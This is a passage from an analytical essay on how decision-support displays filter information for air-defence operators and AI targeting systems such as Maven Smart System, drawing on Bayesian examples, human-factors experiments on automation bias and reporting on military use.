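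Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, worked through a larger case for the Pentagon, also with invented figures. He combined IFF, visual sighting, a data network and technology that recognises an aircraft's type without its cooperation, which together can produce 54 combinations of readings. He assumed that 90 per cent of aircraft were friends (including neutrals) and that declaring a friend hostile was the worst mistake. Under these assumptions, a combination justifies the label "hostile" only if its likelihood ratio exceeds 81. In his tables, only two of the 54 combinations meet this threshold, and they catch just 13 per cent of hostile aircraft. If 99 per cent of aircraft are friends, the threshold rises to 891. The highest ratio of any combination is 270, so none would justify the label.

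The IFF code's value differs between Scenarios A and B only because the share of hostile aircraft sending a civil code differs, and the enemy controls that share. An adversary who learns that a warship's display relies on the civil code has more reason to send one, so a fixed list can help bring about the scenario in which the list fails.

Sensor faults can make an item harmful. If the IFF receiver in Scenario A loses half of all replies, the likelihood ratio of a missing code falls from 18 to 1.8. An operator who knew about the fault would always hold fire, at a loss of 0.30. An operator who didn't know would keep firing at aircraft without a code and would be wrong 38 times in 100, which is worse than having no display. A warning about the fault would reduce the loss by about 0.08. The crew of *Gettysburg* needed such a warning. Horvitz and Barry's engine models allowed for failed sensors,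 which experts could recognise from signs such as a reading that rose when it could physically only fall.

It matters whether cues are independent, because two reports may come from one observation. Ralston notes that a report on a data network may rest on an earlier electronic identification. With a base rate of 1 per cent, one missing code in Scenario A, which has a likelihood ratio of 18, gives a probability of 15 per cent. If another ship relays the same observation and someone counts it as new evidence, the likelihood ratio becomes 18 × 18 = 324 and the probability appears to be 77 per cent, even though the second report contained no new information.

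Independent reports can be far more useful together than separately. Amin and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, and two independent flags mean 83.1 per cent. If treatment requires a probability above one half, either flag alone is useless because it cannot change the decision.

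### Unequal costs and the firing threshold

With equal costs, the operator should fire when the probability of a hostile aircraft exceeds one half. With unequal costs, the threshold is

> cost of hitting a harmless aircraft / (cost of hitting a harmless aircraft + cost of missing an attacker)

The next table converts it into the likelihood ratio that the evidence must exceed.

| Cost of hitting a harmless aircraft : cost of missing an attacker | Fire above this probability | Ratio needed if 30% are hostile | Ratio needed if 1% are hostile |
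| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 : 10 | 9% | 0.23 | 9.9 |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 2.3 | 99 |
| 10 : 1 | 91% | 23 | 990 |

A required ratio below 1 means the operator should fire unless the evidence is clearly against it. That may be tolerable when missiles are already in the air, but it would be disastrous near a busy airway in peacetime.

Suppose that in Scenario A hitting an airliner is ten times as bad as missing an attacker. A missing civil code has a ratio of 18, which is below the required 23, so showing the IFF code alone no longer saves anything, and neither does showing descent alone. But if the two cues are independent, an aircraft that is descending without a civil code has a ratio of 18 × 1.5 = 27, which is enough to justify firing. Showing both items saves only 0.022, but a program that tested them one at a time would find both worthless and show neither.

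Krause and Guestrin (2014) warn in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that choosing observations one at a time generally does not guarantee a good result. They also prove that finding the best set is extremely hard when there are many related variables. This is less of an obstacle for the 18 cues in the officers' list. There are only 18,564 ways to choose six of them, and a computer could try them all if each cue had only a few possible readings.

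The bigger difficulty is getting the probabilities. Ralston doubted that anyone could measure every sensor's performance in all the relevant circumstances, and suggested a panel of experts as a stopgap. He also expected the costs to remain partly a matter of command judgement, so a filter may calculate an item's value precisely from inputs that are guesses.

Reading an item takes time, and Horvitz and Barry subtract the harm done by that delay from the item's value. If reading one item adds 0.02 to the expected loss, the IFF code in Scenario A is still worth 0.215. Reading all 18 cues would add 0.36, which is more than the 0.30 that perfect knowledge could save. Some items also arrive too late to help an operator who must decide in the next few seconds. An altitude trend needs several radar sweeps, and a reply to a radio call may take a minute.

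### Showing everything

For an ideal operator with unlimited time, the filter should show everything and leave the selection to the operator, because extra information can't make that operator's decisions worse. Showing everything also works in the example if the display has two slots, because both cues fit. Assuming that the cues are independent within each scenario, showing both gives a loss of 0.065 in A and 0.10 in B.

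However, the operator has to know which scenario applies. If A and B are equally likely and the operator can't tell them apart, the lowest possible loss with both items on the screen is 0.185, the same as with the IFF code alone. An operator who knows the scenario has an average loss of 0.0825. A line of text such as "hostile aircraft are sending civil codes here" may therefore be worth more than another reading from the aircraft.

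Real people can also do worse with more information. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) used records of people judging whether emails were fraudulent, with or without a computer's prediction. People were right about 79 per cent of the time without the prediction and 76 per cent with it. Accuracy reached about 81 per cent when a program showed the prediction only where it was estimated to help, in at most 30 per cent of cases. The prediction was much more useful for classifying noisy photographs, where accuracy was 77 per cent without it, 85 per cent when everyone saw it, and at best 86 per cent when it was shown selectively.

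The same researchers prove that, under a limited budget, the best rule is to show information where it is expected to reduce errors most, and never where it would increase them. A program that showed the prediction in the most uncertain cases did badly on the emails, because a prediction doesn't necessarily help in a hard case. A filter that automatically adds detail to every ambiguous track could fail for the same reason. The study supports selection in principle, but its method can be used only to decide whether to show one block of information, not which items to choose.

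A milder objection is that the system could keep everything available and let the operator request items. In the experiment in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), an ideal decision maker would always have bought at least three pieces of information, but participants bought fewer than three in 54 per cent of cases, even when the information was cheap. Giacchetta and colleagues compared their program's choices with people's own requests in two studies with a total of 545 participants. The program's choices gave better results for photographs (80 against 77 per cent), but there was no significant difference for emails. People followed the email advice less often when they hadn't asked for it, which may explain why the program had no advantage for emails. None of the participants was defending a ship, so these results are only weak evidence of what operators would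 do.

Showing everything is right when there are few tracks and the operator has several minutes to read them and knows how to interpret the cues in that area. A patrol aircraft shadowing one unidentified plane might meet these conditions, but a cruiser with 100 tracks does not.

### Showing only the combined probability

When there are only two possible actions and the harm from each possible mistake is fixed, the operator strictly needs only the probability that the aircraft is hostile. A program can calculate this probability more reliably than a person under stress, and can use more sources than anyone has time to read. In Ralston's example, adding three mediocre but independent sources cut the share of friendly aircraft wrongly declared hostile from about 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, while the system still recognised half of the hostile aircraft.

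NATO has standardised a method of this kind in STANAG 4162, an agreement on what it calls the Identification Data Combining Process. Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, a paper they presented in October 2000, describe a prototype based on a draft of the agreement, which they adapted for a German air-defence control centre. It works in four steps:

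1. The program converts each source's output into likelihoods, meaning how probable that output would be for each kind of object the source can distinguish.
2. It multiplies the likelihoods from the different sources, on the assumption that their errors are independent.
3. It adds prior data about the forces and traffic in the scenario, which gives a probability for each allegiance, such as own, enemy or non-aligned.
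4. It looks up a table of losses for the current situation, including the alert state and the aircraft's position, and recommends the decision with the lowest expected loss.

This process has no fixed ranking of sources. The people who configure it have to supply prior data for each scenario and a separate loss table for each combination of situational facts. Stroscher and Schneider report that the program reliably detects conflicts between sources and can alert the operator to them, but they give no error rates. The 2009 edition of *STANAG 4162*, which NATO has since replaced, has a chapter on dependencies between sources, so its drafters evidently didn't think simple multiplication was always safe.

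Showing only the combined probability is enough if the program's figures fit the actual scenario and the operator has no information that the program lacks. If the program is still using the figures for Scenario A when the ship is in Scenario B, it will rate a descending aircraft with a civil code as 6 per cent likely to be hostile, when the true figure is 79 per cent. An operator who sees only "6 per cent" can't correct this, but one who sees "civil code, descending" and has heard that the enemy is imitating airliners might be able to.

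A single number also does not distinguish between no evidence and conflicting evidence. With a base rate of 30 per cent, the display would show 30 per cent if no cue had arrived, or if two cues had arrived with likelihood ratios of 20 and one-twentieth. In the second case, the operator should check whether one of the readings is faulty or belongs to a different aircraft.

*Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations* (Couch and Miller, 2025) proposes an aircraft display that shows each sensor's assessment beside the overall one. In one mock-up, the overall assessment is "enemy", although one sensor partly supports "neutral", and the pilot can decide which sensors to rely on or look for more information. The method also counts ignorance separately from belief and disbelief. The paper reports no results from pilots using the display.

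Showing the cues beside the total also creates a risk that the operator will count them twice. An operator who reads "79 per cent hostile" and then notices the descent may become more certain, although the program has already counted the descent. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect, and in their mathematical model a person who makes this mistake can decide worse with a program's advice than without it. The danger grows as the advice and the person's own information overlap more. A note listing the cues that the total already includes might help.

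### Fixing the list that is best on average

Even though no list is best in every scenario, a designer could still choose the fixed list with the lowest average loss over the expected mix of scenarios. If scenarios A and B are equally common and the operator can't tell them apart, the best single item is the IFF code, with an average loss of 0.185. A program that always identified the scenario correctly, displayed it to the operator and showed the best item for it would reduce the average loss to 0.0825.

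No program will always identify the scenario correctly. If it selects Scenario B when the ship is in A, the operator sees "descending" and fires, at an expected loss of 0.40. The opposite mistake gives an expected loss of 0.305, and both are worse than having no information. When the scenarios are equally common, the changing display still beats the fixed one as long as the program is wrong less than about 38 per cent of the time, which seems an easy standard to meet.

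The standard is much harder to meet when one scenario dominates. If 95 per cent of aircraft appear in Scenario A, a display that changes with the scenario saves only 0.01 compared with always showing the IFF code, even if the program recognises every scenario correctly. The changing display loses this advantage if the program misjudges the scenario just over 3 per cent of the time. A fixed list is the sensible choice in such waters unless the program is extremely reliable.

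However, a fixed list that works well on average can fail badly when the enemy changes tactics, even if its record until then was excellent. If the enemy starts to imitate airliners, a crew that still relies on the IFF code will miss 270 of every 300 attackers.

A changing display has a less obvious danger, because the filter already has every reading and can select items by their content. Horvitz and Barry suggest, as one option, showing the smallest set of readings that leads to the action the program rates best, with the rest available on request. On a warship, the operator might then see only the readings that support firing. The display would in effect recommend firing while appearing only to present evidence, and the operator could not easily tell that contrary readings existed. A filter that selects by value therefore needs a rule that keeps strong contrary evidence on the screen.

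When the possible scenarios are few and well known, officers can prepare a list for each one in advance and the captain can switch between them, so neither a universal list nor a program that guesses the scenario is necessary. The boards on Aegis ships prepare packages of automated behaviour in the same way. In the example, a captain who knows which of two prepared lists applies gets the same average loss as the perfect program, 0.0825. The crew can also practise with each list before they need it.

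A prepared list can include branches. Krause and Guestrin distinguish a set of observations chosen in advance from a conditional plan, in which each result determines what to look at next. For example, a plan might begin with the IFF code and show the altitude trend only if the code is missing. With the same number of items, the best conditional plan is never worse than the best fixed set, because it could ignore the earlier results and follow the fixed set. Both approaches depend on someone having foreseen the scenario and estimated its probabilities. If the enemy does something new, the crew may have no list that fits.

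## Experiments on hiding, highlighting and summarising

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that the operator reads every item on the screen and gives it the right weight. Experimenters can test this by giving people the same task with and without a filter, and making the filter wrong on some trials. They then compare how much the filter improves performance when it is right with how much it worsens performance when it is wrong. The harm from a wrong filter needs closer study because in a real engagement it could lead the operator to shoot down an airliner.

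### Dimming the aircraft that look harmless

*Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St. John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005) tested decluttering on 27 experienced US Navy users. In a realistic simulation of naval air defence, the users monitored a crowded airspace and took defensive action against significant threats. An algorithm continuously rated the threat from every aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones.

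Responses to threatening aircraft were 25 per cent more timely than on a display without dimming, and the improvement was largest for threats in outlying parts of the picture. Dimming barely changed users' judgements about which aircraft were significant threats, so it probably helped them find dangerous aircraft sooner rather than assess them better. Users also spot-checked the algorithm's ratings rather than taking them on trust. Twenty-five of the 27 preferred the display with dimming. St. John, Manes and colleagues (2004) give the same figures for 27 Navy experts in a conference paper with the same title, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same experiment.

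Spot-checking dimmed aircraft is mainly a way to discover that a program is often wrong, and it gives much less protection when the program is rarely wrong. Suppose again that an operator needs ten seconds to read each of 100 aircraft, and that the program dims 80 of them. Reading the 20 bright ones takes three minutes and 20 seconds. Checking ten of the dimmed ones brings the total to five minutes, within the seven available. But if the program has wrongly dimmed one attacker, ten random checks among the 80 will find it only one time in eight. An experienced officer would choose better than at random, perhaps by looking first at dimmed aircraft that are flying toward the ship. An average response time for all threats doesn't show how long a crew takes to notice the one that the program has dimmed.

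Someone must also decide how many aircraft the program dims. Dimming more aircraft lets the operator read the rest faster, but makes it more likely that an attacker is among the dimmed ones. Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* assessed an interface of this kind alongside an experiment that compared medium and high decluttering thresholds with no decluttering.

These results apply only to dimming, which leaves every aircraft on the map. Removing a symbol leaves nothing to spot-check, as happened when an AWACS controller deleted the Black Hawks' symbols in 1994.

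Operators also lose information when they look away. A map shows where each aircraft is now, but not that one of them left its airway, turned toward the ship or switched on a fire-control radar during the last minute. In laboratory versions of the air-defence task, people routinely miss such changes. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) tested possible remedies on 35 participants. One is an instant replay, which shows the missed period at high speed. The experimenters doubted its value because a realistic replay makes people search for the changes again, and faster. In this line of experiments, people did significantly better when software detected the changes and kept them on view.

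### Pointing at a target

Highlighting directs attention to one object. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull studied it for the US Army in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (1998), using helmet-mounted displays, which lay symbols over the wearer's view. They published further results in *Human Factors* in 1999. Participants searched a simulated landscape for hidden targets such as tanks and soldiers, and reported what each one was and its bearing. For some targets, a symbol on the display showed where to look. Occasionally the scene also contained a nuclear device, which participants had to report ahead of everything else, but the display never pointed to it.

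The symbol helped people find the ordinary targets but made them more likely to miss the nuclear device. This increase in misses was smaller when the symbol appeared in the wearer's view of the landscape than when it appeared on a hand-held screen. Psychologists call the effect attentional tunnelling. A more accurate filter would not fix it, because the symbol was pointing at a real target when people missed the more important one.

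In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) used an augmented-reality headset to examine what happened when the automation behind different kinds of cue made errors. In related search tasks with such headsets, people found targets faster with cues but also followed wrong cues, slightly more so when the headset gave two kinds at once. They also tended to miss an important target that was unexpected and had no cue, although this was only a statistical trend.

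On a warship, the equivalent of the helmet symbol is a box around the track at the top of the priority list. Even if the box marks the right track, the officers may deal with it quickly and correctly but miss another aircraft approaching from the other side. None of the helmet experiments used a radar display, so the size of this effect at sea is unknown. The box would probably still draw attention away from other aircraft, because the captain of *Vincennes* was already occupied with one fight when the airliner took off.

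An alarm highlights something when a threshold is crossed, and the designer chooses whether it errs toward false alarms or misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) examined alerts about nearby traffic on a cockpit display. A system that gave four false alarms for every miss improved both the pilots' accuracy and their performance on a simultaneous task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that extra false alarms are justified because systems prone to misses harm performance.

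The result supports a filter that raises alarms readily, even if some are false, when they only prompt an officer to look, such as "fire-control radar has locked on". Applying it to labels would be a mistake, because a false "hostile" may lead an officer to shoot down an airliner, while a false traffic alert only makes a pilot glance out of the window.

### Verdicts and evidence

Automation bias can lead people to miss something because the machine did not flag it, or to act on a wrong recommendation when better evidence is in front of them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both effects in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students performed a simulated flight task with instruments that were always right, and half of them also had a computer that prompted them when something needed a response. When the computer failed to prompt, the students who had it responded to 59 per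 cent of events, compared with 97 per cent for students with only the instruments. When the computer recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

Given these figures, a navy could install such an aid in good faith and see its results improve. If operators respond to every event the computer flags, their overall response rate stays above 97 per cent as long as the computer misses fewer than about 7 per cent of events. They would still miss four in ten of the events it failed to flag.

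Experience offers little protection. In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire that the other instruments did not confirm, and the pilots shut the engine down. Many later remembered confirming signs that the simulator had never shown, much as some of the *Vincennes* crew remembered a descending aircraft.

This is the rubber-stamping that Feldman and colleagues predicted, so it matters whether another form of help would cause less of it. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury gave each participant an aircraft-identification aid that reported status (information about the aircraft), recommended a decision or did both. All three kinds of help improved performance by about the same amount when they were accurate. When they were wrong, performance suffered more among people who had received recommendations than among those who had received only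 status information.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) extended the comparison in *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task*. Eighteen participants matched friendly weapons to enemy targets under time pressure. An aid either organised the relevant information or offered ready-made choices, in three versions. When it was right, it reduced decision times. The costs of its errors depended on how often it made them:

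- With an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time, a wrong recommendation damaged accuracy more than wrong information did.
- With an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time, both kinds of help damaged accuracy when they were wrong.

Showing operators evidence is therefore safer than showing them a verdict, probably because they can compare a wrong reading with others that may contradict it, whereas a verdict has already combined the readings. Evidence is still dangerous when the wrong reading looks decisive. The officers on *Vincennes* who heard the Mode II code treated that one piece of evidence as a verdict, and it did as much harm as a verdict could have.

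Recommendations also have advantages, since they are usually right and save time. Suppose, using invented figures, that people given a recommendation decide correctly 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 50 per cent when it is wrong, while people given organised evidence decide correctly 90 and 75 per cent of the time in the same cases. The recommendation then gives better results on average if the aid is right more than about 83 per cent of the time. The crew of a ship under missile attack, with a minute to decide, might reasonably choose the recommendation. Near an airway in peacetime, the remaining errors are likely to involve unusual harmless aircraft, and those are the cases in which a crew most needs its own judgement.

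A program can also prejudge the decision by listing only some actions. St. John, in *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare*, studied a display of possible responses to an aircraft and compared a general list for all aircraft with lists tailored to each type. A tailored list reduces clutter on the screen, but the program must first identify the aircraft. If it mistakes an Airbus for an F-14, it shows the officer the responses to an F-14, whereas a general list would still include the responses to an airliner.

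Adding reasons to a recommendation may help when people have time to examine them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues studied civilians who judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school logic questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was correct. These tasks were very different from air defence, but a tired officer has less time to find the flaw in a reason than someone answering a logic question.

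### Which aircraft should a person decide?

A filter could instead handle the easy tracks itself and pass the hard ones to the operator. *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985), published by the US Army, reports a small experiment on this idea. At the time, the Patriot missile system combined cues by fixed weights and labelled each aircraft. Its officers could override the labels but, according to the report, were unlikely to do so in most cases. The Army was also planning to automate its older Hawk missile system.

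The experimenters recruited 24 people from schools and universities in northern Virginia and paid them six cents for each aircraft they identified correctly. Half the aircraft were hostile. At low load, six aircraft were on the screen at once and a new one appeared every 11 seconds. At high load there were 15, with a new one every four seconds.

The computer used four cues: whether the aircraft was in a safe corridor, its altitude, its IFF reply and its radio frequency. Each indicated the correct identity 60 per cent of the time. Participants could see all four and a fifth cue that the computer did not use, the side of the screen the aircraft was on. This fifth cue indicated the correct identity 76 per cent of the time. The instructions said that the enemy base lay beyond the top left and the friendly base beyond the top right, but they did not say how reliable this cue was.

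Each computer cue had a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the side of the screen had one of 0.76/0.24, or about 3.2. The side therefore outweighed the other four cues unless all four pointed the other way.

The table shows how often people made the best choice when the four cues split two against two. The best choice was to follow the side of the screen. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

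| Division of labour | What the screen showed | Low load | High load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Every aircraft as "unknown" | 74.6% | 61.3% |
| Screening | A label if at least three of the four cues agreed, otherwise "unknown" | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| Override | A label on every aircraft, chosen at random if the cues split evenly | 71.7% | 64.5% |
| Computer alone | No person took part; the experimenters calculated the result | 50.0% | 50.0% |

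At low load, people did about equally well working manually, with override or with screening, and far better than the computer alone. At high load, people working manually or with override got worse, while those with screening kept their full advantage over the computer. The practical differences were smaller than those in the table, because the best choice can still turn out wrong. At high load, people would have identified about 61 per cent of these aircraft correctly with screening and 56 per cent manually.

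Chinnis and colleagues concluded that override was inferior to screening, but their evidence is only suggestive. At high load, the difference between screening and manual work was statistically significant (p = .005), but the difference between screening and override was not. (p = .074). A plausible explanation for override being worse is that the computer gave aircraft with evenly split cues a firm label chosen effectively at random, and nothing distinguished that label from one supported by four cues. In the screening condition, people could use the label "unknown" to decide where to spend their few seconds.

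However, the comparison leaves out the aircraft that screening is most likely to get wrong. It counts only the evenly split ones, to which the word "unknown" drew attention. When three cues agreed against one, screening showed a firm label, and the side of the screen sometimes pointed the other way. In those cases the label was more often wrong than right. From the experiment's own probabilities, here is what a person who always made the best choice could have added per 1,000 aircraft:

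- About 346 aircraft had evenly split cues. The computer alone would get 173 of them right, and following the side of the screen would get 263 right.
- About 200 aircraft had a three-to-one label that the side of the screen contradicted. The label was right for 83 of them, and reversing it would be right for 117.

The person could raise the number of correct identifications from 648 to 772, but more than a quarter of that gain would come from aircraft the computer had already labelled. A participant who attended only to the unknowns would miss that part of the gain. Screening therefore depends on how well the program measures its own uncertainty. This program measured it by how far its cues agreed, which took no account of the best cue because the program did not have it.

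The same probabilities show how much reading a good filter could have spared people. Someone who looked only at the side of the screen would have identified 760 aircraft in 1,000 correctly, 12 fewer than someone who combined all five cues perfectly. The computer's four cues added little to this fifth one, but participants had to discover that for themselves, and some did so much better than others. Over all conditions, the best participant made the best choice in 91 per cent of the evenly split cases, and the worst did so in 56 per cent.

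The experimenters also built in the human advantage by giving people a cue that was better than any of the computer's. A warship's officers may have a similar advantage, such as a briefing that never reached the software. If the software has all the information the officers have, this experiment gives no reason to expect them to do better than it.

### Saying how reliable the aid is

The simplest way to correct for a fallible filter is to tell people how reliable it is. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tried this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), using an aid that, like IFF, interrogates a person in a soldier's sights and reports either "friend" or "unknown".

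Twenty-four participants used the aid in a simulated combat task. The experimenters varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance by response bias, which is how readily someone calls a target hostile regardless of the evidence. A sensible person shoots more readily at an "unknown" when the aid seldom fails to recognise friends. Participants who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately than those who had to work out the reliability themselves.

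A reliability figure given in a briefing soon goes out of date, so Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, put the aid's reliability on the display and compared four designs in two experiments. In simulated combat, people relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol combined the target's identity with the reliability of that identification than when the two appeared separately. With separate symbols, an operator may act on the identity before looking for its reliability. Liebhaber and Feher reviewed earlier studies of how to present uncertain information and also found support for showing it as a picture, which seems to lead to less bias than numbers do and to less risky decisions.

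These findings strengthen the case for a warning like the one the crew of *Gettysburg* lacked. But the experimenters set the reliability of their aids themselves, so they knew what it was. On a real ship, somebody has to estimate it, and an average across locations can be wrong for each of them. If an aid is right 95 per cent of the time over open sea and 50 per cent of the time near an airport, and two thirds of its tracks are over open sea, it is right 80 per cent of the time overall. An officer who relies on that figure will trust the aid too little over open sea and far too much near the airport.

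In *A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays*, St. John, Manes and Osga proposed showing the conditions that make a program unreliable. Many real failures are partial and have known causes. A data link may be down, bad weather may affect a sensor, or a navy may be using a program in a region it was not designed for. The display could mark missing data, list the factors that the program leaves out, and warn when the situation breaks one of the program's assumptions. The researchers pointed out that most laboratory studies instead treat failure as sudden, complete and unpredictable. The only defence against such failures would be to watch the program all the time, which removes most of the reason for having it.

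The operator could then check more in bad conditions and less in good ones. St. John, Manes and Osga wanted a quick check to be easy enough for an overloaded officer, with the underlying data available for a longer check. Fatigue, skill and workload also affect whether an officer should rely on the program, but the designers did not know how, or whether, a display should show this. They developed their proposal by interviewing four experts about choosing an aircraft to intercept an intruder, and it still needs to be tested in an experiment.

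An operator's existing beliefs about AI also affect reliance. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice, those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and those who knew more were better balanced. The participants were members of the public, so the percentages wouldn't carry over to a naval crew, but the pattern suggests a risk in brief training that impresses officers with a system without showing them where it fails.

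The newer work on AI advice broadly agrees with the experiments of the 1980s and 1990s. In the email study by Giacchetta and colleagues, for example, people did slightly worse when everyone saw the computer's prediction. Crude aids alone therefore can't explain the old results. None of the newer studies tested experienced air-defence officers with a current AI system.

### The Navy's prototype in a simulator

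The Navy's programme after *Vincennes* tested a whole set of new windows together, whereas most of the experiments above change one feature of a display. Morrison and colleagues had eight teams of experienced tactical officers work through demanding scenarios close to a coast, using their existing system either alone or with the prototype. With the prototype, the teams made significantly fewer calls to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early in the scenario, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

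The reduction in calls is encouraging because the voice circuit on *Vincennes* was crowded, and someone on it may have mistaken a range for an altitude. Officers who can see a track's history don't have to ask someone to read it out. The experiment also tested the right people in something close to the right setting, as few of the others did.

The trial can't show whether the gain came from the altitude graph, the list of evidence, the row of high-priority tracks or simply a second screen. A designer who copied only the priority row, the cheapest part to build, would have no evidence that it helps by itself. The increase in defensive actions also concerns only one of the two errors. The evidence list was supposed to reduce the other, mistaken attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. To judge whether it did, one would need to compare how many harmless aircraft teams attacked with the prototype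 and without it, and eight teams would produce very few such attacks.

### Rare attacks and rare errors

Half the aircraft in the Army experiment were hostile, but almost none are around a warship in peacetime, and people are more likely to miss targets that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people looking for a target in cluttered images missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. A crew that has watched harmless tracks for weeks may therefore overlook an attacker, whether its track is bright or dimmed, more often than any of these experiments suggest. A crew that has just heard an intelligence warning may instead mistake a harmless track for an attacker.

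The Army's participants also got feedback that an officer at sea may not get. Whenever they made an error, a symbol flashed within about a minute, which is an excellent way to learn how useful a cue is. An officer may never learn what an aircraft that flew past really was.

These experiments did not reproduce the fear of being attacked. The students stood to lose six cents. Experimenters can add noise, time pressure and extra tasks, and the Navy's simulator did produce some of the errors familiar from *Vincennes*, but no participant believed that a missile was about to hit the room. Fear could make people accept a recommendation faster or distrust everything except their own first impression, and these experiments don't show which.

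The rarity of the filter's errors is harder to reproduce in an experiment. To observe enough wrong advice in an afternoon, an experimenter has to make the aid wrong often, as Rovira and colleagues did with error rates of 20 and 40 per cent. Their participants met a mistake every few trials and so had good reason to stay alert. An operator whose filter is wrong once in 50 decisions may go weeks without noticing a mistake. Laboratory studies could therefore underestimate automation bias for the most accurate systems.

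If the program's errors are as rare in an experiment as they are in real use, there will be too few to measure how often users miss them. Suppose that each of 27 naval users meets one attacker that the program has wrongly dimmed, and all 27 find it. With 95 per cent confidence, that result would rule out only a true miss rate above about 10 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 users, all passing the same test without knowing that it was coming.

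## What AI targeting systems in use put before their operators

In the air defence experiments, people watched aircraft move across a screen. On land, a target is often a building or a person, and software may propose it long before anyone fires. A building has no transponder or airspeed to help identify it. The operator needs to know what the building is or who the person is, what people use the building for now, whether civilians are inside, and the age and source of the intelligence.

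The age of the intelligence matters far more on land than at sea. Radar updates a track every few seconds, but a building listed in a database as a barracks keeps that label until an analyst changes it, even if the soldiers left years ago. Live video helps but does not always prevent mistakes, as at Kunduz, where the gunship crew had the hospital in view when they fired on it.

### Maven Smart System

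The US military's main targeting software grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage (Al-Monitor, 2026). Palantir builds the current product, Maven Smart System. Every American combatant command now uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

The fullest public description is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank that drew on Palantir's unpublished documentation and the Pentagon's public demonstrations. The user works on a map that combines many sources of data (179 at US Central Command in 2024). A strike on a newly detected target goes roughly like this:

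1. Computer-vision models search satellite or drone images and put a yellow box around each possible target.
2. A person reviews the model's label.
3. The user selects a target, and the program ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

The software therefore highlights, merges, ranks and recommends. The comparison in the third step is about the weapon. CSIS writes that the interface also includes information about civilian populations, but it doesn't describe how this information appears on screen or say whether a target's entry shows when somebody last checked it.

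The human review in the second step is also narrower than it sounds. Confirming that a yellow box contains a truck or a two-storey building doesn't establish that the building is still a military one, even if the model has labelled every object in the image correctly.

Two users may see different things. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that planners can choose which datasets appear and even program their own displays. An officer who has switched off a layer may not know what it would have shown. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that a soldier in trials used a phone or tablet to approve targeting information and pass it on. A phone has room for far fewer items than a command post screen, so the filter has to leave more out.

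Language models add another layer of summary. Users can ask them questions in ordinary English, and a former Maven official told an interviewer that the models can find patterns in thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude has done this work so far, but the Pentagon has ordered contractors to remove it, an order Anthropic is contesting in court. A replacement might summarise the same reports differently, and operators would have no obvious way to notice.

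The case for this software is that people can't review all the data without it. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, says in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that his staff often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. A filter that finds the one relevant image could protect civilians as well as speed up strikes.

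Whether it does depends on what people do with the time it saves. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, says that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that rough figure is right and software did all the collecting, the same staff could study each target for about 33 times as long, or process about 33 times as many targets without studying each any longer. Armed forces seem to have chosen something closer to processing more targets. In one series of exercises, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 cell with more than 2,000. Commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, according to Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

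CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but gives no error rates to support this. No one has published how long an operator spends on each target. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day*, a second-hand account, describes operators clicking through a "Target Workbench" to approve or disapprove targets, and says the time from detection to strike has fallen from hours to minutes. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel and planners had prepared much of the list beforehand, so this rate doesn't show how long each target was reviewed.

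American officers stress that people make the final decision. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the process and AI controlling it. But software may have narrowed the choice before a person makes it, as in air defence.

### Lavender and the Gospel

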